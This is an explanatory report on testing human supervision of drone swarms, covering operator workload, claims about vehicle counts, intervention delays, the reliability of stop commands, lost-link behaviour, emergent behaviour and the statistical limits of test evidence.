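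The 3.1% may be inaccurate for several reasons. Supervising a swarm is mostly visual work, but the headset had no eye tracker. The researchers filled in the visual part of the score with an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. That number couldn't rise as the display filled up, which would make the total too low. The noise meter failed on every shift, so they replaced its bad readings with random values around the average. Stress also seems to have inflated the score for physical effort, which would make the total too high. It's hard to tell which of these errors was largest.

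The commanders' own ratings are inconclusive. They were usually lower than the calculated scores, but at one point in the last shift a commander who was only waiting gave a rating of 46 while the sensor-based score was 35. On 17 November, the experimenter was distracted and missed the one rating that should have coincided with a high score. Ratings collected during a mission are generally most likely to be missing when the operator is busiest.

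Both commanders were developers of the system who had worked on the project since 2017 and used the display for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what experts can do, but a soldier with a month of training might do much worse or might need a simpler display. Because the missions, weather and equipment changed from shift to shift, the study can't show how workload would have grown if only the number of vehicles had changed.

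### What "one operator controlled 100 vehicles" establishes

A claim about how many vehicles one operator supervised could describe very different achievements, so a tester should first ask how many were active at once. On 16 November, the team had 91 real vehicles in the launch area. In the first 35 minutes, 74 different ones set out, many of them more than once after battery changes. The total reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. The number moving at once is a separate figure, and it fell steeply after the launch as simulated enemies put vehicles out of action. On the final shift, the team had 190 vehicles available, including 50 simulated ones, and used 110, but two commanders shared the work.

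The tester should also find out how often the operator intervened. One commander described launching a prepared mission plan as stressful but "fairly low workload", because there was little to do once it had started. A demonstration of such a plan alone could involve 1,000 vehicles and still show almost nothing about operator control. The commanders at Fort Campbell did more than launch prepared plans. At one point on 16 November, the commander issued 14 orders in about a minute. In an acceptance test, evaluators should change the mission without warning and count how many of the operator's new orders the vehicles carry out.

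Operators nearly always have help from other people. At Fort Campbell, safety spotters watched the vehicles, a crew changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area to reactivate drones that had been "hit". Another team member told the commander which plans and orders to issue. Adams and colleagues describe the commander as the only human responsible for deploying the swarm. Only the commander used the interface to do this, but someone else made some of the decisions. Both commanders said that talking to these helpers added to their workload.

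Finally, a test should establish whether the operator understood what was happening. During one overload, which lasted more than three and a half minutes, the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. On another occasion, the team kept giving orders even though position reports were at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," one commander said. The swarm may still have done what the team wanted, but they could not confirm it at the time, so they did not have positive active control. The study measured workload but did not test the commanders' understanding with a freeze or any similar method.

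### Northrop Grumman's 174 vehicles

The same questions apply to industry demonstrations. The results of the Pentagon's 2026 orchestrator challenge are not yet public, but Northrop Grumman has given a detailed account of an older demonstration. Taranta and colleagues report that in November 2021 the company's team demonstrated "one user controlling 174 platforms", with 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles. The demonstration took place at the exercise that Adams and colleagues studied, where Northrop Grumman led the other team.

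The number is larger than any in the laboratory studies, but "controlling" could mean either that all 174 vehicles were moving on the operator's orders or that all 174 were connected and ready to receive orders. Adams and colleagues mention that the other team had 181 vehicles in the launch area for the last joint shift, which is close to 174. But their own team used only 110 of its 190 vehicles on that shift, so the number in the launch area is a poor guide to the number in use. A tester would need the movement records to know which meaning applies.

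Intervention is easier to assess from the design. The operator sketches a command, such as an overhead scan, and the software divides the area and assigns the vehicles. This keeps the effort per order nearly constant as long as the vehicles carry out their orders. When one doesn't, the operator can ask a "swarm health engineer" to investigate the fault or have individual vehicles commanded separately.

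That engineer fills one of five roles in the team. A swarm commander sets the objectives and changes the plan, the operator turns the plan into orders, and the engineer monitors the network and the vehicles' condition. A field operations officer manages launches, recovery and safety, and support staff do the physical work. Taranta and colleagues say that each role carries as much responsibility as one person could handle without becoming overloaded, which implies that one person could not do the whole job. With one person in each role, the ratio would be about 35 vehicles per person instead of 174, and it would normally be lower still because field support usually takes several people.

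Some of this help might become unnecessary. Taranta and colleagues say the exercise needed a field operations officer because of its safety rules and the vehicles' short battery lives, and they expect to need fewer support staff as the technology matures. The commander and the health engineer are harder to remove, because they do planning and fault-finding that the operator would otherwise have to do.

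This also affects who should take a freeze test. If the operator knows where the groups are and the engineer knows which vehicles have failed, neither of them alone could fully describe a split in the swarm. Testers could question them separately and then measure how long they take to combine what they know. If the armed forces plan to deploy the swarm with only an operator, the operator should take the tests without the engineer.

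### Finding the limit for the search swarm

To measure fan-out for the search swarm, testers could run the same mission with 25, 50 and 75 vehicles, using operators who did not help build the system. Every run should include the same faults, such as a split in the swarm, a few missing vehicles and a minute of late position reports, and different operators should work through the swarm sizes in different orders. Testers should report workload for the worst five minutes as well as for the whole mission.

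The number of vehicles one operator can supervise is likely to depend on the task being measured. Suppose operators' orders meet the 90-second limit 98% of the time with 25 vehicles, 96% with 50 and 88% with 75, against a target of 95%. Suppose they also notice within 30 seconds that the swarm has split in 93% of cases with 25 vehicles, 78% with 50 and 60% with 75, against a target of 90%. One operator can then move 50 vehicles but can safely supervise only 25. The developer could raise the limit of 25 with a better alert for splits, add a second person to watch for them, or accept a swarm of 25.

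## Testing intervention, delay and lost contact

An operator who notices that the search swarm has split still has to get the stray vehicles back. This takes several stages, and a delay in any of them leaves less time for the others.

### From noticing a problem to confirmed compliance

Suppose five vehicles leave the search area and head towards the aircraft approach path, which is 120 seconds away. The times below are invented. Each stage takes longer than its "slow" time in 5% of trials.

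| Stage | What marks its end | Typical time | Slow time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The screen shows the vehicles outside the area | 5 s | 15 s |
| Noticing | The operator mentions the problem aloud | 12 s | 35 s |
| Deciding | The operator confirms an order | 8 s | 20 s |
| Transmission | The first vehicle receives the order | 2 s | 15 s |
| Spread | The last of the five vehicles receives it | 10 s | 30 s |
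| Response | All five have turned back | 8 s | 15 s |
| Confirmation | The screen shows that they have turned back | 5 s | 15 s |

With typical times, the vehicles turn back after 45 seconds, which leaves 75 seconds to spare. With slow times, they turn back after 130 seconds, which is 10 seconds too late.

A poor radio link slows reporting, transmission, spread and confirmation together. If the stages were independent, they would rarely all be slow at once, and adding up their slow times would be too pessimistic. Testers should therefore time the whole correction as well as each stage, using the total to decide whether the swarm passes and the stage times to find what the developer should fix.

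Testers cause the fault themselves so that they know when it began and can time the stages that follow. The vehicles and the ground station record events against a shared clock, and independent tracking shows when each vehicle turned. Without a shared clock, an order could appear to arrive before the operator sent it.

How quickly the operator receives confirmation determines whether there is time to try again if an order fails. With typical times, the operator can tell after 50 seconds that an order has failed, and a second order would turn the vehicles back after 78 seconds. With slow times, there isn't enough time for a second order. It would be reasonable to require enough time for two attempts.

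### What a delay does to an operator

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated ground robots around a 100-metre square in search of 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found very little. In one condition, orders took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and information about the robots took another 10 seconds to reach the operator.

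Operators found an average of 16.7 targets with the delay and 19.9 without it. The robots moved at half a metre per second, so they could cover 10 metres in the 20 seconds before the operator saw the effect of an order. A search aircraft flying at 10 metres per second would cover 200 metres in that time.

In a third condition, the delay remained, but the software drew a shadow ahead of each robot to predict its position. People then found 18.9 targets, not significantly fewer than with no delay. The software predicted each position from the robot's heading and speed, so the shadow would probably work less well for vehicles turning to avoid something. Testers should try it during such manoeuvres before relying on it.

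### Why it can help to wait

The same experiment introduced neglect benevolence, the finding that a swarm can do better if the operator waits for it to settle before giving the next command. When the operator ordered a new heading, each robot misjudged it by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its heading with those of its neighbours, until every connected group agreed on a heading. A second order given before the robots had averaged out these errors added new ones. Meanwhile, robots heading in different directions could lose the neighbours they needed for averaging.

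People gave about 18 commands with the delay and 28 without it, and the swarm stayed better connected when they gave fewer. Walker and colleagues took this as evidence for neglect benevolence. But the better-connected swarms found fewer targets, presumably because the harm from the delay outweighed the benefit of staying connected.

Operators also had a command that pulled the robots together and spaced them out. When operators used it frequently, the robots strayed further from the ordered heading. When they used it rarely, the swarm covered less ground with the six robots needed to find a target. Both groups of operators found about the same number of targets. Kolling and colleagues report in their survey that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse. This is true of coverage and connectedness, but it is an overstatement if performance means the number of targets found.

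The mathematical case is stronger. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined the effect formally, proved that it exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for the best time to send a command. If the operator waits for time *t* before sending the swarm to a new formation, and the swarm then needs time *C(t)* to get there, the total is

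$$T(t) = t + C(t)$$

Neglect benevolence exists if some wait reduces the total of waiting and travel time. A 10-second wait, for example, does this only if it saves more than 10 seconds of travel.

This sounds odd, but a simple case shows how it can happen. Suppose a swarm 400 metres wide is closing up to a width of 100 metres, and its speed of closing is proportional to the distance it still has to go:

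$$w(t) = 100 + 300e^{-t/50}$$

The operator now wants a width of 200 metres. If the order goes out immediately, the swarm slows down as it approaches 200 metres and takes about 184 seconds to get within five metres of it. If the operator waits, the swarm keeps narrowing quickly towards 100 metres and passes through 200 after 55 seconds. An order at that moment would hold it at the right width, although real aircraft have momentum and would overshoot. If the operator waits 100 seconds, the swarm is already too narrow, and the total time, including the wait, rises to about 224 seconds, longer than if the order had gone out immediately.

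People can learn this kind of timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants watched a swarm move towards one formation and chose when to send it to another. With practice they came close to the best time, and displays showing the quantities on which the robots were converging could improve their performance. Thome demonstrated the effect on real wheeled robots in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014).

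Calculating the exact best moment to intervene is complicated. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating how settled a swarm is from the time since the last command, how closely it follows the ordered heading and how well it holds together. A display could use these measures to mark the swarm as "settling" or "settled".

### Stopping can't wait

None of this is a reason to delay a stop command. Waiting 55 seconds gets the swarm into formation sooner, but the calculation doesn't account for what the vehicles might hit in the meantime. Stopping also doesn't require the vehicles to agree on anything. In Walker and colleagues' simulation, the stop command told every robot to switch off its motors.

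An interface can advise the operator to wait before changing a formation, but it should send a stop command immediately. Aircraft that can hover need room to brake, and most fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air and can only circle. Testers should give the stop command at the worst moments, such as in the middle of a turn or two seconds after another order, and measure how close the vehicles come to one another.

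Stopping a swarm can also be dangerous. In December 2024, drones collided during a 500-drone light show in Orlando, and one seriously injured a child. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths, and the show's position was seven degrees out of line. After the collisions, the pilot judged that letting the show continue was safer than pausing it, given the steps needed to pause it and recover the drones. The remaining drones finished without another incident.

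That doesn't prove a pause would have been worse, and a light show isn't a swarm in the strict sense. But an operator shouldn't have to work out during an emergency whether the stop procedure is safe. Testers should try the procedure with vehicles out of position, since that is when an operator will need it.

### How often a stop reaches all 50 vehicles

If each of 50 vehicles independently receives a stop command with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them receive it is

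$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

So in about 40% of attempts, at least one vehicle keeps going. For all 50 to receive the command 99% of the time, each vehicle must receive it with probability

$$0.99^{1/50} \approx 0.9998$$

which allows about one miss in 5,000 instead of one in 100.

Sending the command twice seems to be enough to solve this. If the two broadcasts are independent, a vehicle misses both with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the chance that every vehicle receives at least one is 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

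But the broadcasts may not be independent. If a vehicle misses the first because it is behind a hill, it will probably miss a second one sent a moment later. If the same vehicles miss both, the figure stays at 60.5%. Repeating the broadcast doesn't help if the transmitter is faulty, either. If it fails 2% of the time, no number of broadcasts from it can stop the whole swarm more than 98% of the time. A second transmitter in another place, on a different frequency and with its own power supply, would help more than a third broadcast from the first.

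Acknowledgements can also be lost. If each one also arrives with probability 0.99, the operator receives all 50 in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). In another 24%, every vehicle receives the command but at least one acknowledgement is lost. The operator can't distinguish these cases from those in which a vehicle missed the command, so the system should keep repeating the command to any vehicle that has not acknowledged it.

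To show 99% reliability with 95% confidence, testers need 299 consecutive attempts in which every vehicle receives the command. They should spread these over different sites, radio conditions and formations, because 299 successes over one flat field would be weak evidence of reliability in hilly terrain.

The designers can also make each vehicle keep flying only while it receives a regular "continue" signal. A jammed radio then stops the swarm instead of preventing a stop, but missed signals can also cause unnecessary stops. Suppose the signal goes out every second, each vehicle misses 1% of signals at random, and it stops after missing two in a row. In a 40-minute search, 50 vehicles would make about 12 unnecessary stops. If they waited for three misses, there would be one unnecessary stop in about every eight searches. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, so the true number would be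 higher and testers would have to measure it.

### What vehicles do when they lose contact

A vehicle needs a lost-link behaviour, which is what it is programmed to do when it loses contact with the operator. The usual choices are to hold position, return, land, or continue within preset limits, and each can be dangerous.

| Behaviour | When it makes sense | Main hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Short interruptions in open space | Blocks other traffic and uses up the battery |
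| Return | The vehicle knows its position and the way back is clear | Many vehicles converge on one place, which may have moved or gone |
| Land | There is clear ground below and little battery left | People, roads or water below, and the loss of the vehicle |
| Continue within limits | An empty area and a task that an interruption would ruin | The operator can't correct a mistake |

US Navy tests have shown the risks of holding position, even though it seems the most cautious choice. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California and another had smashed into its side and vaulted over the deck. A person with direct knowledge blamed a mixture of software failures and human error. In an earlier exercise, described in a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats,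 but they rejected their inputs, automatically idled and became a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. Neither report gives a lost link as the cause, but a boat that holds position after losing contact would obstruct other vessels just as much.

Returning aircraft can overload the landing site. If the site can take one aircraft every 10 seconds, the last of 50 lands after more than eight minutes and needs enough battery to wait. The aircraft also have to know where they are, which is difficult if the interference that cut the radio has also blocked satellite navigation. Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) reports that a Navy aircraft centre has shown that a drone can navigate and land on a ship without GPS or a pilot's control. This helps a single aircraft return, provided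 the ship is still there. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asks what happens if the controlling ship is lost. The aircraft would then need somewhere else to land.

Contact often fails for only part of a swarm. Suppose 20 of 50 vehicles lose contact behind a ridge and turn for home. The other 30 still have orders to search, but their cohesion rule pulls them after the 20. A vehicle in lost-link mode should therefore signal this to its neighbours so that they stop following it. The 20 may also regain contact as they climb over the ridge, resume the search, lose contact again and repeat the cycle until their batteries run out.

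A sensible compromise might be for the search swarm to continue for 10 seconds, hold for 60 and then return, landing only as a last resort. Testers would then have to cut the link for slightly less and slightly more than each time limit, for one vehicle, for half the swarm and for all 50. They should also restore it at awkward moments, such as just after the vehicles start for home.

### Can human intervention make things worse?

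Some evidence suggests that operators should interfere less. By the time a person has seen a problem and sent an order, the vehicles have reacted to one another many times, so the order may fit a situation that no longer exists. In Walker and colleagues' experiment, delay reduced the number of targets people found. In the comparison of beacons with selection, robots wandering by themselves collected more information on the open map than robots with an operator. Kolling and colleagues cite work by Nagavalli's team in which badly timed commands could split a swarm into separate groups.

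However, these results depend on the task and the interface. The survey by Kolling and colleagues also covers a small study in which swarms with a human operator found radiation sources significantly better than fully autonomous ones. In another study, operators did better when they could switch between letting the swarm spread out by itself and directing parts of it than when they could do only one of these. The predictive display also recovered most of the targets lost to delay, which suggests that part of the problem was what people could see. The beacon task was also simple enough to favour automation.

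Having no way to intervene can be worse still. In June 2025, a drone boat under tow in California unexpectedly switched to autonomous mode. According to an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), its software required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects, so it sped away while still tied to the towboat, whose captain had no means of taking control. The towboat capsized, and the drone then turned towards the captain in the water. Other crews rescued him about three minutes after the trouble began, much longer than the 45 seconds in the example timeline. DefenseScoop reported that the Navy ended the test early.

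I think the disagreement mostly comes down to speed.

Two drones 20 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second collide in one second, so collision avoidance has to be automatic. If a group drifts towards an airport for two minutes, an operator has time to act, and may know about the airport when the swarm's software has no record of it. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, notes that operators can serve as a failsafe, but also that adversaries often jam military radio channels. Each vehicle therefore needs onboard limits that still apply when nobody can contact it.

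Testers can measure the effect of intervention by running the same simulated fault twice from the same starting point, once with the operator acting and once without. Suppose that in 100 pairs of runs, intervention prevents 30 boundary breaches and causes four. Intervention then results in 26 fewer breaches overall, but the four it causes are worth investigating separately, since a better display or a warning about timing might prevent them.

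### Testing late, partial, conflicting and mistaken commands

In most of the tests so far, the operator gives the right order and the vehicles receive it intact. Testers should also deliberately include wrong orders and orders that arrive corrupted or not at all. The criteria below are again only examples.

| Fault | What testers do | Illustrative criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Late command | Delay an order by 5, 20 and 60 seconds, for all vehicles and then for half | No vehicle carries out an expired order to move, but every vehicle obeys a late stop |
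| Partial command | Deliver an order to 10, 25 and 40 of the 50 vehicles | The screen identifies the vehicles without the order within 10 seconds, and no vehicles collide |
| Conflicting commands | Send "go east" and "stop" almost together, in a different order to each half | Every vehicle stops, whichever command arrives first |
| Mistaken command | Have the operator send a plausible wrong order without knowing it is wrong | The operator notices and reverses it before any vehicle leaves the area |

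Delaying an order for only half the swarm can change where the group ends up as well as when it gets there. According to a summary of Nagavalli's doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, changing only when some robots updated their shared estimate could shift the value the whole swarm agreed on. Testers should therefore compare the swarm's final position with the one it reaches when every message arrives on time.

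Brown, Kerman and Goodrich describe a useful procedure for testing partial commands in *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*. They simulated 100 agents that could either travel as a flock or circle in a ring, and tried to switch them from one behaviour to the other by influencing between 10 and 100 of them. After 200 seconds they removed the influence and waited another 50 to see whether the new behaviour lasted. Without this second wait, a tester could pass a swarm that obeys only while the operator keeps influencing it. The "operator" was a fixed program, so the results don't show how well a person would do.

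The same work suggests that reversing a mistaken command may not undo its effects. When Brown and colleagues increased the distance over which agents aligned with their neighbours, a ring could turn into a flock. When they reduced the distance again, the flock did not turn back into a ring, even at settings where the agents had circled before. A tester should therefore check what the vehicles do after a reversal, because the operator's screen could show the correct setting while the swarm still behaves wrongly.

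Some mistaken commands should never take effect. In the towing accident, an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock on the boat's autonomous mode. Engineers later added a physical button to block such messages and made the boats display their mode prominently. To test a fix like this, evaluators should send the same message with the button in each position, then ask someone standing beside the vehicle which mode it is in and how to stop it.

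## Why emergent behaviour is hard to cover by testing

Every test described so far begins with a fault that somebody anticipated, such as a late order or a false position reading. A swarm can also go wrong in ways that nobody anticipated. The US directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), therefore requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". But testers can analyse such behaviour only if it appears during a test, and it may not appear for several reasons.

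### Group requirements and individual code

The search swarm's requirements describe what 50 vehicles must achieve together, such as searching every part of a valley, while its code specifies only how each vehicle reacts to its neighbours. As with the flocks that split, a gap in the search can open even when every vehicle follows its rules. Designers have to work out which individual rules will produce the group behaviour they want, and there is no general method for doing so.

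Writing the requirement is hard even for a single robot. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers who don't specialise in autonomy might write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, which is a contradiction because the tool is an object. Or they might delete everything that seems untestable, leaving the designer with only a vague goal.

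Code coverage, a common measure of software testing, doesn't help much either. It is the share of a program's code that runs during a test. Reynolds's three rules are so short that a few seconds of simulated flight could run all of them, giving 100% coverage before the flock has met an obstacle.

### Counting the combinations

Coverage in the broader sense is the share of the conditions a system may meet that testing has sampled well enough to support a conclusion. Eight factors might affect the search swarm: wind, visibility, terrain, radio losses, position errors, the number of vehicles, their spacing and the order they receive. If testers try each factor at five levels, the number of combinations is

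$$5^8 = 390{,}625$$

Flying each combination once for 40 minutes would take about 30 years without a break. A hundred computers, each simulating the mission at 100 times real speed, would finish in about 26 hours, so this many combinations is manageable in simulation.

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. Its guidebook gives no calculation, but the factors listed in its chapter on coverage are enough to reproduce the figure. The chapter lists ten weather factors, such as humidity and sun angle, and eight terrain factors, such as vegetation and snow. If each factor has five levels, there are 3.8 trillion combinations, and the same hundred computers would need about 29,000 years to test them all. The chapter also lists bystanders, teammates and opponents, which would add more combinations.

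The guidebook suggests that fast simulation can test autonomy software in trillions of scenarios. That is plausible for brief decisions by one component. If each decision takes a millisecond to simulate, 1,000 processors can simulate a trillion in under 12 days. Simulating trillions of 40-minute missions with 50 vehicles isn't plausible, and the guidebook also warns that some autonomy software may only behave realistically at normal speed.

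Testers don't need to run every combination. The Department of Defense recommends starting with single components, using statistics to choose the most informative tests, and dropping conditions in which the system will obviously fail or easily succeed. A few dozen well-chosen runs could include all 700 pairings of a level of one of the eight factors with a level of another. This works well for failures that depend on two conditions. But the swarm might split only when the wind is strong, the vehicles are far apart and the radio is losing half its messages. Those three factors have 125 combinations, and 40 runs can include at most 40 of them.

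The guidebook says little about swarms. A case study is planned for a future edition, and the current one mentions that simulations can model swarm dynamics, but its chapter on coverage does not discuss them. This is a serious omission because the arrangement of the vehicles is itself a factor to test. If each of 50 vehicles may or may not have lost contact, there are 2⁵⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Many of these are equivalent because the vehicles are interchangeable, but the positions of the lost vehicles still matter. Losing five scattered vehicles may do no harm, while losing the five that link two halves of the swarm could split it.

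### An abrupt change in the Vicsek model

Testing at five levels also assumes that nothing important happens between them. In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, described a model in which that assumption can fail, even though it has only one rule. Particles move at a constant speed across a square, and any that leave on one side re-enter on the other. At each step, every particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a set radius, including itself, and adds a random error:

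$$\theta(t+1) = \langle\theta(t)\rangle_r + \Delta\theta$$

The error Δθ can be anything from −η/2 to η/2, so η measures the noise. To find out how well the particles agreed on a direction, the researchers added up their velocities and divided by what the total would be if they all moved the same way:

$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_i\right|$$

Here N is the number of particles and v is their speed. The result is 1 when they all move in the same direction and close to 0 when they move at random.

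With 300 particles, low noise and a high density, the whole group settled on one direction. With low noise and a low density, the particles formed smaller groups, each of which moved in its own direction. With much more noise, the particles moved more or less at random, although the rule was identical in all three cases.

Vicsek and colleagues found that agreement disappears at a critical level of noise, η_c, and that just below this level

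$$v_a \propto (\eta_c - \eta)^{0.45}$$

This curve gets steeper as noise approaches the threshold. The formula only describes noise levels close to the threshold, but extending it to all noise levels roughly illustrates the shape. If agreement were perfect without noise, v_a would be 0.73 at half the critical noise, 0.35 at 90% of it, 0.13 at 99% and zero at 100%. It would fall more over the last tenth of that range than over the first half. Testers who measured at 70% and 90% and extended a straight line would expect 0.24 at the threshold instead of zero.

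Physicists disagree about how abrupt the change is. Vicsek and colleagues called it continuous, meaning that agreement falls steeply to zero without a jump. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reports that it is still continuous with up to 131,044 particles, and *Criticality and the Onset of Ordering in the Standard Vicsek Model* (Baglietto, Albano and Candia, 2012) also describes a continuous change. But *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) cites research that compares it to the change between a liquid and a gas. If that comparison is right, the group could switch suddenly and might not switch back when the noise returned to its earlier level.

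The dispute matters to testers because a continuous decline gives some warning, while a jump may give none. In either case, a swarm of 50 is too small to have a perfectly sharp threshold. Vicsek and colleagues also saw large fluctuations near the threshold, so a single test there could easily be misleading.

The critical noise threshold also varies with the density and size of the system, according to *Phase transitions in swarming systems*, so a noise level that is safe for 20 vehicles may not be safe for 50. An operator can easily miss a change in density, because the model measures density relative to the distance over which particles react to one another. Fifty vehicles spread over 12 square kilometres that react to neighbours within 500 metres have a density of about 1.04. If hills or interference cut that range to 300 metres, the density falls to about 0.38, as it would if 32 of the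 50 vehicles were lost, but the operator's screen would still show 50 healthy aircraft.

Ignoring a factor that doesn't matter under one set of rules can be dangerous under another. In Vicsek and colleagues' simulations, changing the speed a hundredfold made no difference, so someone testing that model could avoid many runs by ignoring speed. But in the study of flocks that react to predators, faster flocks were more likely to break up.

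The model's numbers don't apply to real aircraft, since its particles can't collide or leave the square. Some changes in a swarm are also gradual, with no threshold. In the simulations that matched the ten-drone flights, the group grew steadily more compact as researchers raised the alignment weight.

### How small differences grow

In the Vicsek model, each particle averages the directions of its neighbours within a set radius. If those directions exactly cancel out, there is no average direction, and the calculation becomes 0/0. *Comment on "Novel type of phase transition"* identifies this flaw and proposes three fixes: the particle can keep its old direction, include the nearest particle outside the radius, or leave out the farthest one inside it.

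The comment calls exact cancellation fairly likely, though it should be rare if the software stores directions to many decimal places. Near-cancellation is probably the bigger problem for a real swarm, and none of the three fixes addresses it. If one vehicle is heading at 0 degrees and its only neighbour at 179, the average is 89.5 degrees. If the neighbour is heading at 181 degrees, the average is 270.5. A two-degree difference in the neighbour's heading therefore nearly reverses the first vehicle's new heading, and each vehicle that reacts to it may pass the difference on.

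Machine learning can add to this sensitivity. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, machine-learning systems "often exhibit chaotic changes in response to small input variations". If a vehicle uses such a system to recognise obstacles, a slight change in the light could make it swerve, and its neighbours would react to the swerve without having detected the change in light themselves.

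If a difference in position doubles every 10 seconds, one metre becomes about a kilometre in 100 seconds. Two tests with the same settings can end very differently, because no crew can place 50 aircraft in exactly the same positions twice. One successful run of each of the 390,625 combinations would therefore be weak evidence. Showing 95% reliability would take 59 runs of each combination, or about 23 million runs in total.

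### What a run of successes can show

Testers can avoid counting combinations by sampling missions at random and recording how often the swarm fails. The calculation that gave 59 orders for a 95% target also works in reverse. After n trials without a failure, it gives the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with that result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

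If a swarm completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. After 3,000 such trials, it is about 0.1%. At 40 minutes each, 3,000 flights take 2,000 hours, or just over a year at eight flights a day. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence level, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The rule is appealing because it works for swarms of any complexity, but it assumes that the trials are independent and represent real missions, that the system doesn't change, and that testers recognise every failure. The table shows 3,000 apparently successful trials with one assumption violated at a time.

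| What goes wrong | Effect on the 0.1% bound |
|---|---|
| Testers fly 100 trials on each of 30 days, and all the trials on a given day succeed or fail together | There are really only 30 trials, so the bound is about 10% |
| Only 30 of the trials take place in strong wind | The bound for strong wind is about 10% |
| The developer changes the software after trial 2,700 | The new version has 300 trials, so its bound is 1% |
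| Testers notice only half of all failures | The bound doubles to 0.2% |
| An opponent chooses the conditions | The trials give no bound |

A swarm that keeps learning during its missions changes even without an update. The Department of Defense warns that test results for such systems show only how they behaved at the time of testing.

### Fifty copies of the same program

Developers can reach a large number of trials sooner by counting vehicles instead of missions, but this can overstate the evidence. If 50 vehicles complete 100 missions with no failures, counting each vehicle separately gives 5,000 trials and an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. But all 50 vehicles run the same software, and on each mission they meet much the same weather, maps and radio conditions. If a fault would affect all of them, it has had only 100 chances to appear, and the bound is 3%.

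Shared software also weakens one of the main arguments for swarms, that the group can survive the loss of a few members. If each vehicle fails on 1% of missions, independently of the others, the chance that ten or more of the 50 fail on one mission is about 7 in 100 billion. If a tenth of each vehicle's failures instead come from a fault that stops every vehicle at once, such as an error in the shared map, the swarm loses all 50 on one mission in 1,000. Each vehicle still fails on 1% of missions in both cases, so tests of single vehicles would not reveal the difference.

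Engineers can divide the software into modules, which makes each part easier to test. However, the Department of Defense warns that hidden links between modules can let failures spread and make their causes hard to diagnose. Engineers can also give the vehicles software from different developers so that they are less likely to fail together, but the vehicles may then disagree with one another.

### Other autonomous systems

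*Lessons in Learning* (2025), a study by Josh Wallin of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines disagreement between autonomous systems. It argues that groups of these systems can have vulnerabilities that don't appear when testers test one system alone.

It opens with a fictional scenario set in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions, which are drones that can wait over an area before striking a target. They come from different manufacturers. One identifies the object as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming prevents them from asking a human, and their batteries are running low.

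Both drones could have passed their own tests. If each identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree in

$$2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$$

of cases. That sounds alarming, but identical software could be worse. Two drones that always make the same mistakes never disagree, and are both wrong 5% of the time. The two different drones are both wrong in only 0.25% of cases. Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning, provided that the designers have decided what the drones should do about it. A test of one drone can't check that decision.

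The scenario shows how a conflict could arise, but not how often. The same problem could affect the unarmed search swarm if it met another organisation's drones over the same valley. Each group might pass a collision-avoidance test by turning away and then resuming its route, but together they could keep blocking each other until their batteries ran low.

CNAS (2025) pointed out that crews can rely on intuition, training and communication, while developers have to program autonomous systems in advance to coordinate. Its study therefore recommends standards for behaviour, such as rules for keeping out of one another's way, as well as standards for exchanging data. It also recommends that testing authorities check that systems are compatible and that developers share simulation tools.

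Testing every pair of system types together would be a lot of work. Twelve types of autonomous system in one area make 66 pairs, and an update to one type means retesting 11 of them. Even then, the tests might miss problems that arise only when three types are present. The Department of Defense likewise regards tests of how systems work together as necessary but not sufficient to find every emergent behaviour.

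### Opponents who adapt

Random trials can estimate how often a swarm will fail in conditions that arise by chance, such as weather, but not how often it will fail against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. If a swarm fails in only one of 10,000 equally likely conditions, 3,000 random trials have about a 26% chance of including that condition. Testers will probably miss it and report a failure rate below 0.1%. That is correct for random conditions, where the true rate is 0.01%. But an opponent who discovers the condition and can recreate it could make the swarm fail every time.

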